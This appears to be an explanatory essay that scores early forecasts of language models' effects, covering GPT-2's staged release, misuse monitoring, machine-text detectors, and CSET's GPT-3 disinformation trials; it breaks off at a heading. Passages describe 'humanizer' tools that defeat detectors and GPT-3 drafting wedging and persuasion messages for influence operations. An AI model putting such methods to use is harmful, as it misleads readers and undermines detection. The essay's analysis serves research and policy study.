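# How accurate were early forecasts of language models' effects on science and society?

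## The forecasts of 2019 to 2022 and how to score them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. It can then write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT made these models familiar, policy researchers, forecasters and the companies that built the models published predictions about how they would affect science and society. By late 2026, there is enough evidence to check many of those predictions.

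In April 2022 a group at the University of Michigan published *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022), a report on the effects the group expected from language models, with scientific research as its main example. *What's in the Chatterbox?* predicted that scientists in countries where English is not the main language might try the models for translation at first, but "the outputs will likely be filled with errors and this practice will stop".

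That sentence contains two forecasts, which need to be scored separately. The claim about errors is a capability forecast, a statement about what a technology will be able to do, and tests of translation quality can settle it. The claim that scientists will stop is an impact forecast, a statement about what people or institutions will do because of the technology, and only evidence about scientists' habits can settle it. The first forecast could be right and the second wrong, since people sometimes go on using a bad tool, and Okerlund and colleagues warned that researchers might not notice the poor translations at first. They expected errors because developers trained the models mostly on English text and to a lesser extent on Chinese, so translation would suffer, particularly in languages with few digitised texts.

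The sentence also gives no date and doesn't specify how many scientists must give up the practice, or in which languages, before it counts as stopped. Eight pages earlier, the same authors expected researchers in non-English-speaking countries to use the models to translate texts "more accurately" and to check their grammar. A scorer who uses that earlier sentence is testing nearly the opposite prediction.

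### What the models are, and how fast they changed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), based on the text so far. The program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns these probabilities during training, when software compares its predictions with the word that actually follows at each point in real documents. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, to make the correct word slightly more probable next time.

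GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first language model to set off a public argument about consequences. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It could translate and summarise a little without being trained specifically for either, because web pages contain examples of both. But even on familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

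GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, compared its basic operation to a phone's autocomplete and reported what surprised researchers at a Stanford University workshop on the model. GPT-3 could do tasks such as translating English into French with few or no examples. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, and the change seemed to have come simply from more data and computing power. Unlike a chess program, which has one use, GPT-3 had an unusually large number, and users were likely to find more, so nobody could forecast its effect on society by working through a complete list.

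OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a standalone web page with a single text box. It gained a million users in five days and reached 100 million weekly users by November 2023, 400 million by February 2025 and 800 million by October 2025, according to 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on the company's own usage data, found that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have had it.

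Language models have also become more capable. In 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2's ability to write coherent text for a page or more as an advance. In September 2026 it introduced agents meant to take on ongoing responsibilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluates publicly available ones for skills relevant to AI research and development. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

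The forecasters had seen GPT-2 or GPT-3, but people went on to use much stronger models. Whether that counts against the forecasters depends on what they wrote. A forecast about GPT-2 alone should be scored only on GPT-2. But OpenAI mostly wrote of "systems like GPT‑2", and Okerlund and colleagues wrote about language models in general and expected them to get better at imitating human writers. Those forecasts should be scored on the later models as well.

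### Who made the forecasts

Six sets of forecasts cover most of the subject. OpenAI published one with GPT-2 and another with GPT-3. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a study of disinformation in 2021. A workshop in October of that year considered influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to shape a target audience's opinions. The Michigan group predicted language models' effects from the history of similar older technologies, a method it calls the analogical case study. For instance, American highways displaced more than 30,000 Black and immigrant families a year in the 1960s, and the group expected data centres to displace low-income residents in the same way. The last set consists of numerical forecasts, mainly about how well models would do on tests.

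| Date | Authors | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, on GPT-2 | Developers' judgement, from the model's output and test scores | Useful applications, misuse, detection |
| 2020 | OpenAI, on GPT-3 | Developers' judgement, with experiments on the model | Misuse and other social effects |
| 2021 | CSET, Georgetown University | Trials of GPT-3 on disinformation tasks | Machine-written disinformation |
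| October 2021 | Workshop on influence operations | Discussion among specialists | Propagandists' use of language models |
| April 2022 | University of Michigan | Analogical case study | Science, publishing, work, inequality, the environment |
| 2021 and 2022 | Forecasters in competitions and tournaments | Probabilities and numerical estimates | What the models would be able to do |

Some well-informed people declined to predict. Participants in the Stanford workshop doubted whether using a language model to write propaganda would be cheaper or more effective than hiring people to do it, and Lynch reported that most wanted to understand the economics before judging the threat. That position was defensible in 2021, but it can't be scored because no later event could have contradicted it.

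### Direction, size, timing and cause

A forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so each one needs checking on four points.

Direction is whether the thing forecast rose, fell or happened at all. Okerlund and colleagues expected language models to reduce the number of citations in scientific papers overall. They gave no size, so a fall of one per cent would satisfy the forecast. They were more specific about size when they wrote that the models would "completely eliminate" certain kinds of technology work, such as social media moderation. If half of all moderators lost their jobs to language models, that forecast would be right about direction but wrong about size.

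Nearly all the forecasts made in words are weakest on timing. The Michigan report uses "eventually" and "in the long run" instead of giving a year. Because an undated prediction can always come true later, the fairest approach is to score it on the evidence available in late 2026, more than four years on, and to call it wrong only if events have gone the other way. If little has happened yet, the prediction can't be judged either way.

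Scoring should also account for why a forecast came true. If scientists had stopped translating with language models because journals prohibited it, the Michigan prediction would have come true, but not for the reasons given, so its success wouldn't justify more trust in the reasoning behind it. This matters for anyone who hopes to reuse a forecaster's method, since only the reasoning carries over to the next technology.

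The four checks lead to one of four verdicts. A forecast is *right* if what it described happened in the stated direction and with any stated size and date. It is *partly right* if the direction was correct but the size, date or cause was not, or if only one half of a two-part claim came true. It is *wrong* if the measured outcome went against it, or if a stated deadline passed without the event. It *cannot be scored* if its wording fits any outcome, or if nobody has measured the outcome well enough to tell.

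### Forecasts that cannot lose

Much of what people wrote about language models falls under the last of those verdicts, usually because it says only what "could" happen. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that systems like GPT-2 "could be used to create" writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation between languages and better speech recognition. It could "also imagine" misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam, along with "other applications we can't yet anticipate". Each item states only a possibility. The appearance of writing assistants would confirm the first one, but their absence wouldn't refute it, because the models could have been used that way even if nobody did so. The phrase about unanticipated applications covers anything not on the list.

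Such lists were still useful because laboratories gave other people specific misuses to watch for, and few readers in early 2019 would have come up with them on their own. But a list of possible misuses can be useful without being evidence of accurate forecasting.

Within a few lines of the Michigan report, policymakers "might" use the models to gauge public opinion, patients "could" use them to summarise medical research, and the models "will" produce enormous social change. For scoring, "will", "likely" and "we expect" commit the writer to an outcome being more probable than not, whereas "could", "may" and "might" do so only if the surrounding text adds a commitment. "Likely" is still imprecise, because a writer can use it to mean 60% or 95%, and a single miss counts much more against a 95% forecast.

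A forecast that predicts only a small quantity, or depends on a loose condition, is almost as hard to prove wrong as one that says "could". The day after the Michigan report came out, its senior author, Shobita Parthasarathy, was asked whether people might use language models to produce fake papers. In the interview, Scientific American's *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science* (April 2022), Parthasarathy answered that some would if it was easy and they thought it would help their careers. That is a sensible answer, but it is hard to see how it could have been wrong. Among millions of scientists, a handful of cases is enough for "some", and if there had been none, the explanation could be that it had not been easy. A forecast of how many fake papers would appear, or of what share of journals would have to retract them, would have been much more useful.

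Forecasts of things already under way deserve little credit for a different reason. They can be scored and are usually right, but the same is true of the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today. Anyone who predicted in April 2022 that researchers would use a language model to search the scientific literature for answers was describing a product that, as Scientific American noted, a San Francisco firm called Ought was already building. Participants in the Stanford workshop deserve some credit for agreeing that future models would learn from images and sound as well as text, because they met shortly before OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 that made pictures from written descriptions. But Lynch's account of their discussion was not published until February 2021, after the release, and it included DALL-E, the first example of what they had predicted, in the same paragraph as the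 prediction.

### Scoring a probability

Where a forecaster gives a number, arithmetic can replace some of this judgement. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, one who gave 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave 90% scores 0.01. If the event had not happened, the 10% forecast would score 0.01, the 90% forecast would score 0.81, and the 50% forecast would still score 0.25. Someone who answers 50% to every question therefore averages 0.25 while conveying no information, which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark.

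Squaring the gap means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive gives a perfect 0 seven times in ten and the worst possible 1 the other three times, for an expected score of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the minimum is at *p* = *q*.

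Under this score, forecasters show skill mainly on questions where the default forecast scores badly. Suppose everyone knows that a trend already under way is very likely to continue, so a forecaster with no special knowledge gives it 95% and an expert gives it 99%. If it continues, they score 0.0025 and 0.0001, so the expert's extra knowledge improves the score by only 0.0024. Now suppose the conventional view gives an event a 10% chance and a better-informed forecaster gives it 60%. If it happens, their scores are 0.81 and 0.16, an improvement of 0.65.

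One result proves little, however, because events with a true probability of 10% still happen one time in ten, and a forecaster who correctly said 10% then scores 0.81. Only an average over many questions separates a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. The Brier score also requires a stated probability, which most of the forecasts in the table above lack. A forecast of a test score, such as a range of percentages by a certain date, has to be scored differently, by whether the result fell inside the range and, if not, how far outside.

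### Hindsight, selection and forecasts that change the result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was beforehand. It affects the person scoring a forecast more than the person who made it. OpenAI's 2019 list included "more capable dialogue agents", with no more emphasis than better speech recognition. The phrase looks prophetic after ChatGPT, but a reader in 2019 was looking at a model that needed several attempts to produce one good page.

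People can also misremember forecasts in the other direction. In December 2026 极客公园 wrote that when ChatGPT launched, nobody would have dared to claim that a web page that plain would start such an acceleration. That may be true of the page, but seven months before the launch Okerlund and colleagues had written of the technology that "we expect that they will be widely used". The remedy for both errors is to go back to the exact wording and read it with the meaning it had on the day of publication.

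The choice of which predictions to score can decide the result. People remember and republish predictions that came true or failed spectacularly, and forget the rest. The six sets in the table are ones that people noticed at the time, and all but the last come from American institutions, so their record doesn't show how the average forecaster did. Selection also matters within a single document. The Michigan report makes dozens of predictions, and someone with a case to make could fill a page with either its successes or its failures. Its translation sentence counts as one prediction if scored whole and as two or three if split. An overall percentage of correct forecasts would therefore mean very little, and the verdicts on particular claims are more informative.

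A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. OpenAI thought people might misuse GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. In May 2019 it moved to what it called staged release, publishing the model in steps of increasing size and watching for harm in between. Someone who finds hardly any misuse in those months cannot tell from that alone whether the forecast was exaggerated, the delay worked, or the misuse went unseen. OpenAI allowed for the last possibility when it listed "unobservable uses" among the things it had to estimate.

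Some authors made forecasts in order to change the outcome. Anticipatory governance is the practice of exploring a technology's possible effects early enough to influence its development and its rules, and the Michigan report ends with several pages of recommendations to regulators, publishers and developers. Okerlund and colleagues would presumably have been glad to be wrong about much of what they feared. They also made some of their forecasts conditional. They wrote that language models would fail to open up international science "unless the corpora become much more diverse", referring to the collections of text on which developers train the models. If developers did diversify the corpora and the models then opened up international science, that forecast would not have been wrong.

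A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts, which especially complicates the laboratories' record. OpenAI predicted better dialogue agents and then built the best-known one. A company that forecasts its own products has inside knowledge and the means to make the forecast come true, while university groups and forecasting tournaments have neither. Scoring forecasts that may have influenced their own outcomes means first checking whether anyone acted on the prediction, then looking for a comparison, such as a similar model that another group released without the same precaution. Without a comparison, if the predicted harm doesn't occur, that is only weak evidence against the forecast.

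## OpenAI's 2019 forecasts for GPT-2: misuse, ease of use and detection

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time over nine months. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. In May it released the 355-million-parameter model and published text samples from all four sizes so that other researchers could build detectors and look for biases. The 774-million-parameter model followed in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release. Its headline was stronger than anything in the original announcement, where OpenAI had written of "concerns about malicious applications".

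*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, explained why OpenAI released the model in stages. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to study the risks of a weaker model before publishing a stronger one. The delay would also give the public time to get used to mistrusting what they read "a little more".

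A delay like this works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs in August, partly to show that reproducing the model was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a complete staged release to learn from.

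### The uses OpenAI listed

In its February announcement, OpenAI named four useful and four harmful things that people could do with systems like GPT-2. The table shows scores for a stronger claim, that people would actually use language models for each purpose.

| Use listed in February 2019 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | Right | By November 2019 Grammarly had tested GPT-2 for correcting grammar, and Deep TabNine used it to complete computer code |
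| More capable dialogue agents | Right | ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 |
| Translation learned without paired texts | Right | GPT-3 could translate from English to French with few or no examples |
| Better speech recognition | Cannot be scored | Speech recognition can improve for other reasons, and OpenAI named no measure |
| Misleading news articles | Right | Investigators have documented influence operations that used language models |
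| Impersonating people online | Cannot be scored | OpenAI stated no amount, and a rise in impersonation would not show that models were the cause |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Right | The same influence operations produced posts |
| Spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) | Cannot be scored | The same problem as with impersonation |

OpenAI's 2019 list of potential misuses left out cheating by students, which became one of the most visible misuses. OpenAI added "fraudulent academic essay writing" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

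### Watching for misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce, but it was unsure how to describe the risk. Over the following months, its staff and partners looked for signs of misuse. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials, and built their own test cases of misuse.

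Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might have an ideological motive or just be curious. The middle tier was people who could program a malicious product, such as a tool for flooding websites with spam. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of which work for states.

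The monitors found no direct misuse of GPT-2 on the public forums. People there discussed misusing it, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to press coverage of the February announcement. This discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. Some discussed spam and phishing, but nobody appeared to have written code for either. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

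Monitoring forums reveals very little about top-tier actors, because governments and organised criminals don't plan their operations in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and reported that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They also had evidence that serious misuse was technically possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) trained copies of GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and the copies soon produced text consistent with each.

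OpenAI assessed misuse again in its May 2020 paper on GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and "no successful deployments". Professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of the most skilled groups. They thought language models might not be worth much investment for these groups, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were still at an early stage.

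The paper described a propaganda program that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. Its operator needs less labour than before, but somebody must still read every post to catch the bad ones, which limits how far the operation can grow. OpenAI judged the threat from low- and mid-skilled attackers "not immediate", but said that large improvements in reliability could change this. It suspected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more.

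CTEC was more worried. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (September 2020) argued that GPT-3 had overcome many of GPT-2's limitations. A user no longer had to train the model on extremist material, because it could pick up the pattern from a few tweets or forum posts in the prompt. In CTEC's tests, GPT-3 wrote antisemitic text in Russian from instructions in English. CTEC tested what the model could do, while OpenAI's monitors looked at what people were doing with it, so both accounts could be accurate. Specialists had not settled whether commercial spam or state disinformation deserved more attention, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which came out of a workshop on GPT-3, left the question open.

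### Whether the alarm was wrong or early

The alarm about misuse of GPT-2 itself was wrong, as far as anyone could see. The staged release may have prevented some misuse, but anyone could download the full model from November 2019. Half a year later, OpenAI's monitors still knew of no successful misuse by the less skilled attackers they could observe. The forecast can't be scored for states and organised criminals, because most evidence of their misuse would have been hidden.

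OpenAI had worried about large language models in general, though, so its warning can be read as early. That reading is generous because the warning had no date. The 2020 version deserves more credit because it specified that reliability was still missing, which later readers could check.

A recent experiment suggests how much more reliable language models have become. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts. The study discarded 47 of 92,000 rewrites, about one in 2,000, because they were cut off or empty. This test is easier to pass than OpenAI's, since a complete rewrite can still contain mistakes. But GPT-2 had needed several attempts to produce one good page, and OpenAI's hypothetical propaganda program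 failed one time in a hundred. The 2020 forecast was right that misuse would follow once models became reliable, as it did with influence operations and disputed student essays, but the forecast didn't include a date.

### Four trends and a public interface

Solaiman and colleagues ended with four trends to monitor. They expected language models to run on more kinds of device, including phones. This forecast was right but safe, because the company Hugging Face had already made the smallest GPT-2 run on iPhones. The larger change was toward models that run on a company's servers, which most people came to use through services such as ChatGPT.

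The forecast that text would become more controllable was right and mattered more. In 2019 developers steered a model by training it further or by building in special codes, as the software company Salesforce did with its CTRL model. Nakajima and Mizuno told their models, in ordinary English, to write one paragraph of no more than 250 words for a general reader and output nothing else. They had to trim a chatty opening or closing remark from only 0.4% of the results.

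"More risk analysis" is harder to judge. The heading reads like a forecast, but the text under it mostly explains that nobody knew how to compare two models' potential for misuse, and calls for research. A call for research can't be scored, but if the heading was a prediction that more people would study the risks, it was right, since organisations such as METR now exist to test AI models.

The last trend was easier tools. In 2019, using a model generally took some knowledge of machine learning and access to suitable computers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that better tools "will broaden the number of actors" able to use one. Talk to Transformer, a website launched by the developer Adam King in May 2019, already let anyone try GPT-2. The forecast was right, and ChatGPT's text box later broadened use on a scale they didn't try to estimate. Of the four forecasts, this one was the most informative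 about what happened next, because it covered who would use the models as well as what the models could do.

It was difficult to get GPT-2 to write convincing messages in bulk without close supervision, and Solaiman and colleagues thought this gave people an incentive to build a public interface for mass-producing text. They compared it to LOIC, a tool that lets people with no technical skill join in overwhelming a website with traffic. They called such an interface a substantial threat but said that it was "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". About seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI itself opened a commercial interface to GPT-3, through which other companies' programs could request text. The forecast was partly right. An interface appeared, but OpenAI built it for paying customers, whereas Solaiman and colleagues had been thinking of attackers.

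### Detecting machine-written text in 2019

The harm machine-written text could do depended partly on whether anyone could recognise it. OpenAI's first detector was a simple statistical program that learned which words and pairs of words were more common in GPT-2's output than in human writing. On an even mix of the two, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to its 40 most probable words at each step, which makes the writing more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

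OpenAI built a stronger detector by further training RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, on examples of human and GPT-2 text. It recognised the largest GPT-2 model's output with about 95% accuracy, but accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached around 70 English words. Attackers could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews without updating its simple detector, that detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

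In November 2019 OpenAI judged 95% too low for a detector to stand alone, and in August it had put the likely requirement for practical use at 99.9% to 99.99%. The reason is that most writers are innocent. Let *b* be the share of texts that a machine wrote, *t* the share of those that a detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of human texts it wrongly flags. The proportion of its accusations that are false is then

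*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]

Suppose a model wrote one in ten of the essays that students submit. If a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about a third of the essays it flags are by innocent students. If it catches 99.9% and wrongly flags 0.1%, that share falls below 1%.

Based on these results, OpenAI called detection from the text alone "a long-term challenge" and expected it to get harder as models grew. Solaiman and colleagues thought that people, too, would probably find machine text harder to recognise. But they described research showing that training helped, and that a program that highlighted suspiciously predictable words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. They declined to draw strong conclusions about how well automated detection would work in the short run, because no detector was perfectly accurate and studies often assumed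 an attacker with limited means.

### Detectors from 2023 to 2026

At first, detection looked worse than OpenAI had forecast. In January 2023 the company released a detector for text from many different models. According to *AI Correction* (2023), it caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If one essay in ten were machine-written, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would have been written by humans. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a notice now on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

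Later commercial detectors did far better, especially at not mistaking human writing for machine writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, and neither made a mistake. With no errors in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but two larger tests of Pangram suggest that it flags human writing much less often than that. Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged one. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version on 9,687 human texts of several kinds, and it flagged none. One of that paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but Nakajima and Mizuno, who work at a Japanese university and a national research institute, got a similar result.

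| Detector and test | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector, 2023 | 9% | 74% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Pangram 4.1, Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% of fully machine-written texts |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Desai and colleagues | 1 of 9,687 | About 3% of fully machine-written texts |

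The best detectors now meet the standard OpenAI set in August 2019 for false positives, but not for catching machine text. The wide range in Nakajima and Mizuno's result shows why. Their models condensed a human abstract into key points and wrote a new abstract from them, so the ideas were human and only the wording was the machine's. Desai and colleagues also found such texts the hardest to detect. The best general-purpose models they tested recognised machine wording in about 80% of them, compared with about 97% when the ideas also came from a machine. Abstracts are also short, which already made detection harder in 2019.

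Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors can be compared directly with OpenAI's from 2019 because they used the smaller of the two RoBERTa models that OpenAI had tried. Detectors trained on rewrites by the same model they were judging typically caught 99.9% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human abstracts. That is better than OpenAI's results with GPT-2, although abstracts from a single journal are easier to classify than text from all over the web. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 new models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between one model and the next. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which the researchers used without retraining, missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

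OpenAI was right that detection would be "a long-term challenge", but the steady decline in accuracy it expected as models grew has not appeared. The share of rewrites that the detector Pangram missed had no significant relationship with a model's release date, and GPT-5's rewrites were the easiest to catch. Release date is only a rough stand-in for size, which developers often keep secret. Still, detectors since 2023 have mostly struggled because they go out of date suddenly when a new model starts favouring different words.

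Larger models also turned out to be good detectors. In 2019, GPT-2 was worse than OpenAI's simple word-counting program at detecting GPT-2's writing. Desai and colleagues later gave 72 recent models a text and simply asked them to judge who had written it. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the wording 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time in November 2026. Across these models, detection skill closely tracked general ability. OpenAI had allowed for better detectors, but its forecast treated the growth of models only as a help to people evading detection.

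Machine-written text also carries more information about its origin than the early forecasters assumed. Okerlund and colleagues warned that people could use language models to spread disinformation "without a trace". In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though the best result for models from eight other laboratories was 35%. One analogy from Okerlund and colleagues was more accurate. After the typewriter made forgery easier, courts and businesses turned to document examiners, who could link a page to a particular machine, and Okerlund and colleagues imagined a similar job for text from language models. Software now does part of that job. It can also identify people, which none of these forecasts mentioned. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

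### Cheating and suspicion in universities

Okerlund and colleagues based their forecast about students on plagiarism software. Turnitin, whose software compares essays with a large database of earlier work, had started what they called a technological arms race, with websites and paid essay writers helping students to evade it. They expected language models to start another. Instructors would adopt ever more sophisticated detection, students would try to stay ahead of it, and companies would sell tools to both sides. In the long run this would foster "cultures of suspicion on a massive scale".

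The arms race happened. Some companies sell detectors, and others sell "humanizers", programs that reword machine-written text to evade detection. Humanizers often work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested academic writing and found that the detector Pangram's high scores for machine-written text largely disappeared after humanizing. The arms race was already under way in 2022, but the group specified who would take part and who would profit.

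The forecast was less accurate about instructors, because many universities have stopped using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after estimating that it could have wrongly flagged around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which quotes the university's memo. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that almost 1,500 of the flags were false. *Why universities are turning off the 'AI polygraph'* (Davison, 2026) describes a growing number of institutions doing the same, including major South African universities.

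Washington State's figure of 1,500 wrongly accused students is an estimate that assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. At the 0.02% rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the same 150,000 assignments would produce about 30 false flags, though that rate may not carry over to another product or to student writing. False-positive rates also depend on a detector's settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero labeled very few of them "AI", but including "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence increased the number of false positives about tenfold. Results can also depend on the product. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about 118 of 1,000 news articles. In 108 of those, Pangram flagged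 AI use and GPTZero labeled the article human-written.

Some universities have dropped or questioned these tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University cited new contract terms in *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London, like other British universities, was reviewing its use of plagiarism software, in its case over AI training. Withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that detection has failed.

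The forecast of mass suspicion can't be scored, because the Michigan group didn't say how to measure suspicion and complaints about detectors don't measure it. Individual cases do fit the forecast. In May 2026, as Desai and colleagues recount, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for trusting the answer. The author was later cleared.

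In 2019, OpenAI advised combining detection scores with other evidence, such as human judgement or records of how long a text took to write. Solaiman and colleagues named education as one area where such records might become necessary. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended with a finding of "not responsible", because the detector's score was the only evidence.

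## Forecasts that propagandists would use language models

OpenAI's monitors had looked for people misusing GPT-2 and found none on public forums. Researchers at CSET instead tried to misuse GPT-3 themselves. They had free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public, and tested it on six kinds of writing that disinformation campaigns often need. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported the results in May 2021.

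| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to fit a different viewpoint | Reasonably good with little human help, in a small study |
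| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory | Matched the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages to members of a group, often a racial or religious one, to prompt action or deepen divisions | Credible within minutes when a person worked with the model, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change readers' views on foreign policy | Changed some survey answers when people chose which messages to show |

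For wedging and persuasion, the researchers worked with GPT-3 as what they called a human-machine team, in which a skilled person writes the prompts and edits or selects the output. Seeding depended more on quantity. GPT-3 often made false statements, but this hardly matters when the task is to write conspiracy theories. Vice quoted the researchers' argument that spreading many stories might raise the odds of one going viral. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test this on the public.

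CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help people in a disinformation campaign write messages of moderate to high quality on a much larger scale, but would not replace them all. It compared GPT-3 with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election. At its height, the agency had a team of 400 publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's judgement that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole agency.

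The researchers were more cautious about what adversaries would do. They thought that governments such as China's and Russia's could deploy a model like GPT-3 and could almost certainly find the computing power to train one. But they found it hard to know whether those governments would choose to deploy one, and wrote that their study showed the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated disinformation. Their capability forecast was right, but they made no scorable forecast about adoption.

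Six days after CSET's report came out, The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) called GPT-3 "useless for the troll farms". It argued that the model produced too much gibberish and that a propagandist could get text more easily by copying popular statements from radical forums. This claim was about 2021, and none of the operations described below is known to have used a language model before 2023. One of them relied on copying until September 2023, then switched to a language model.

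### What the 2021 workshop expected

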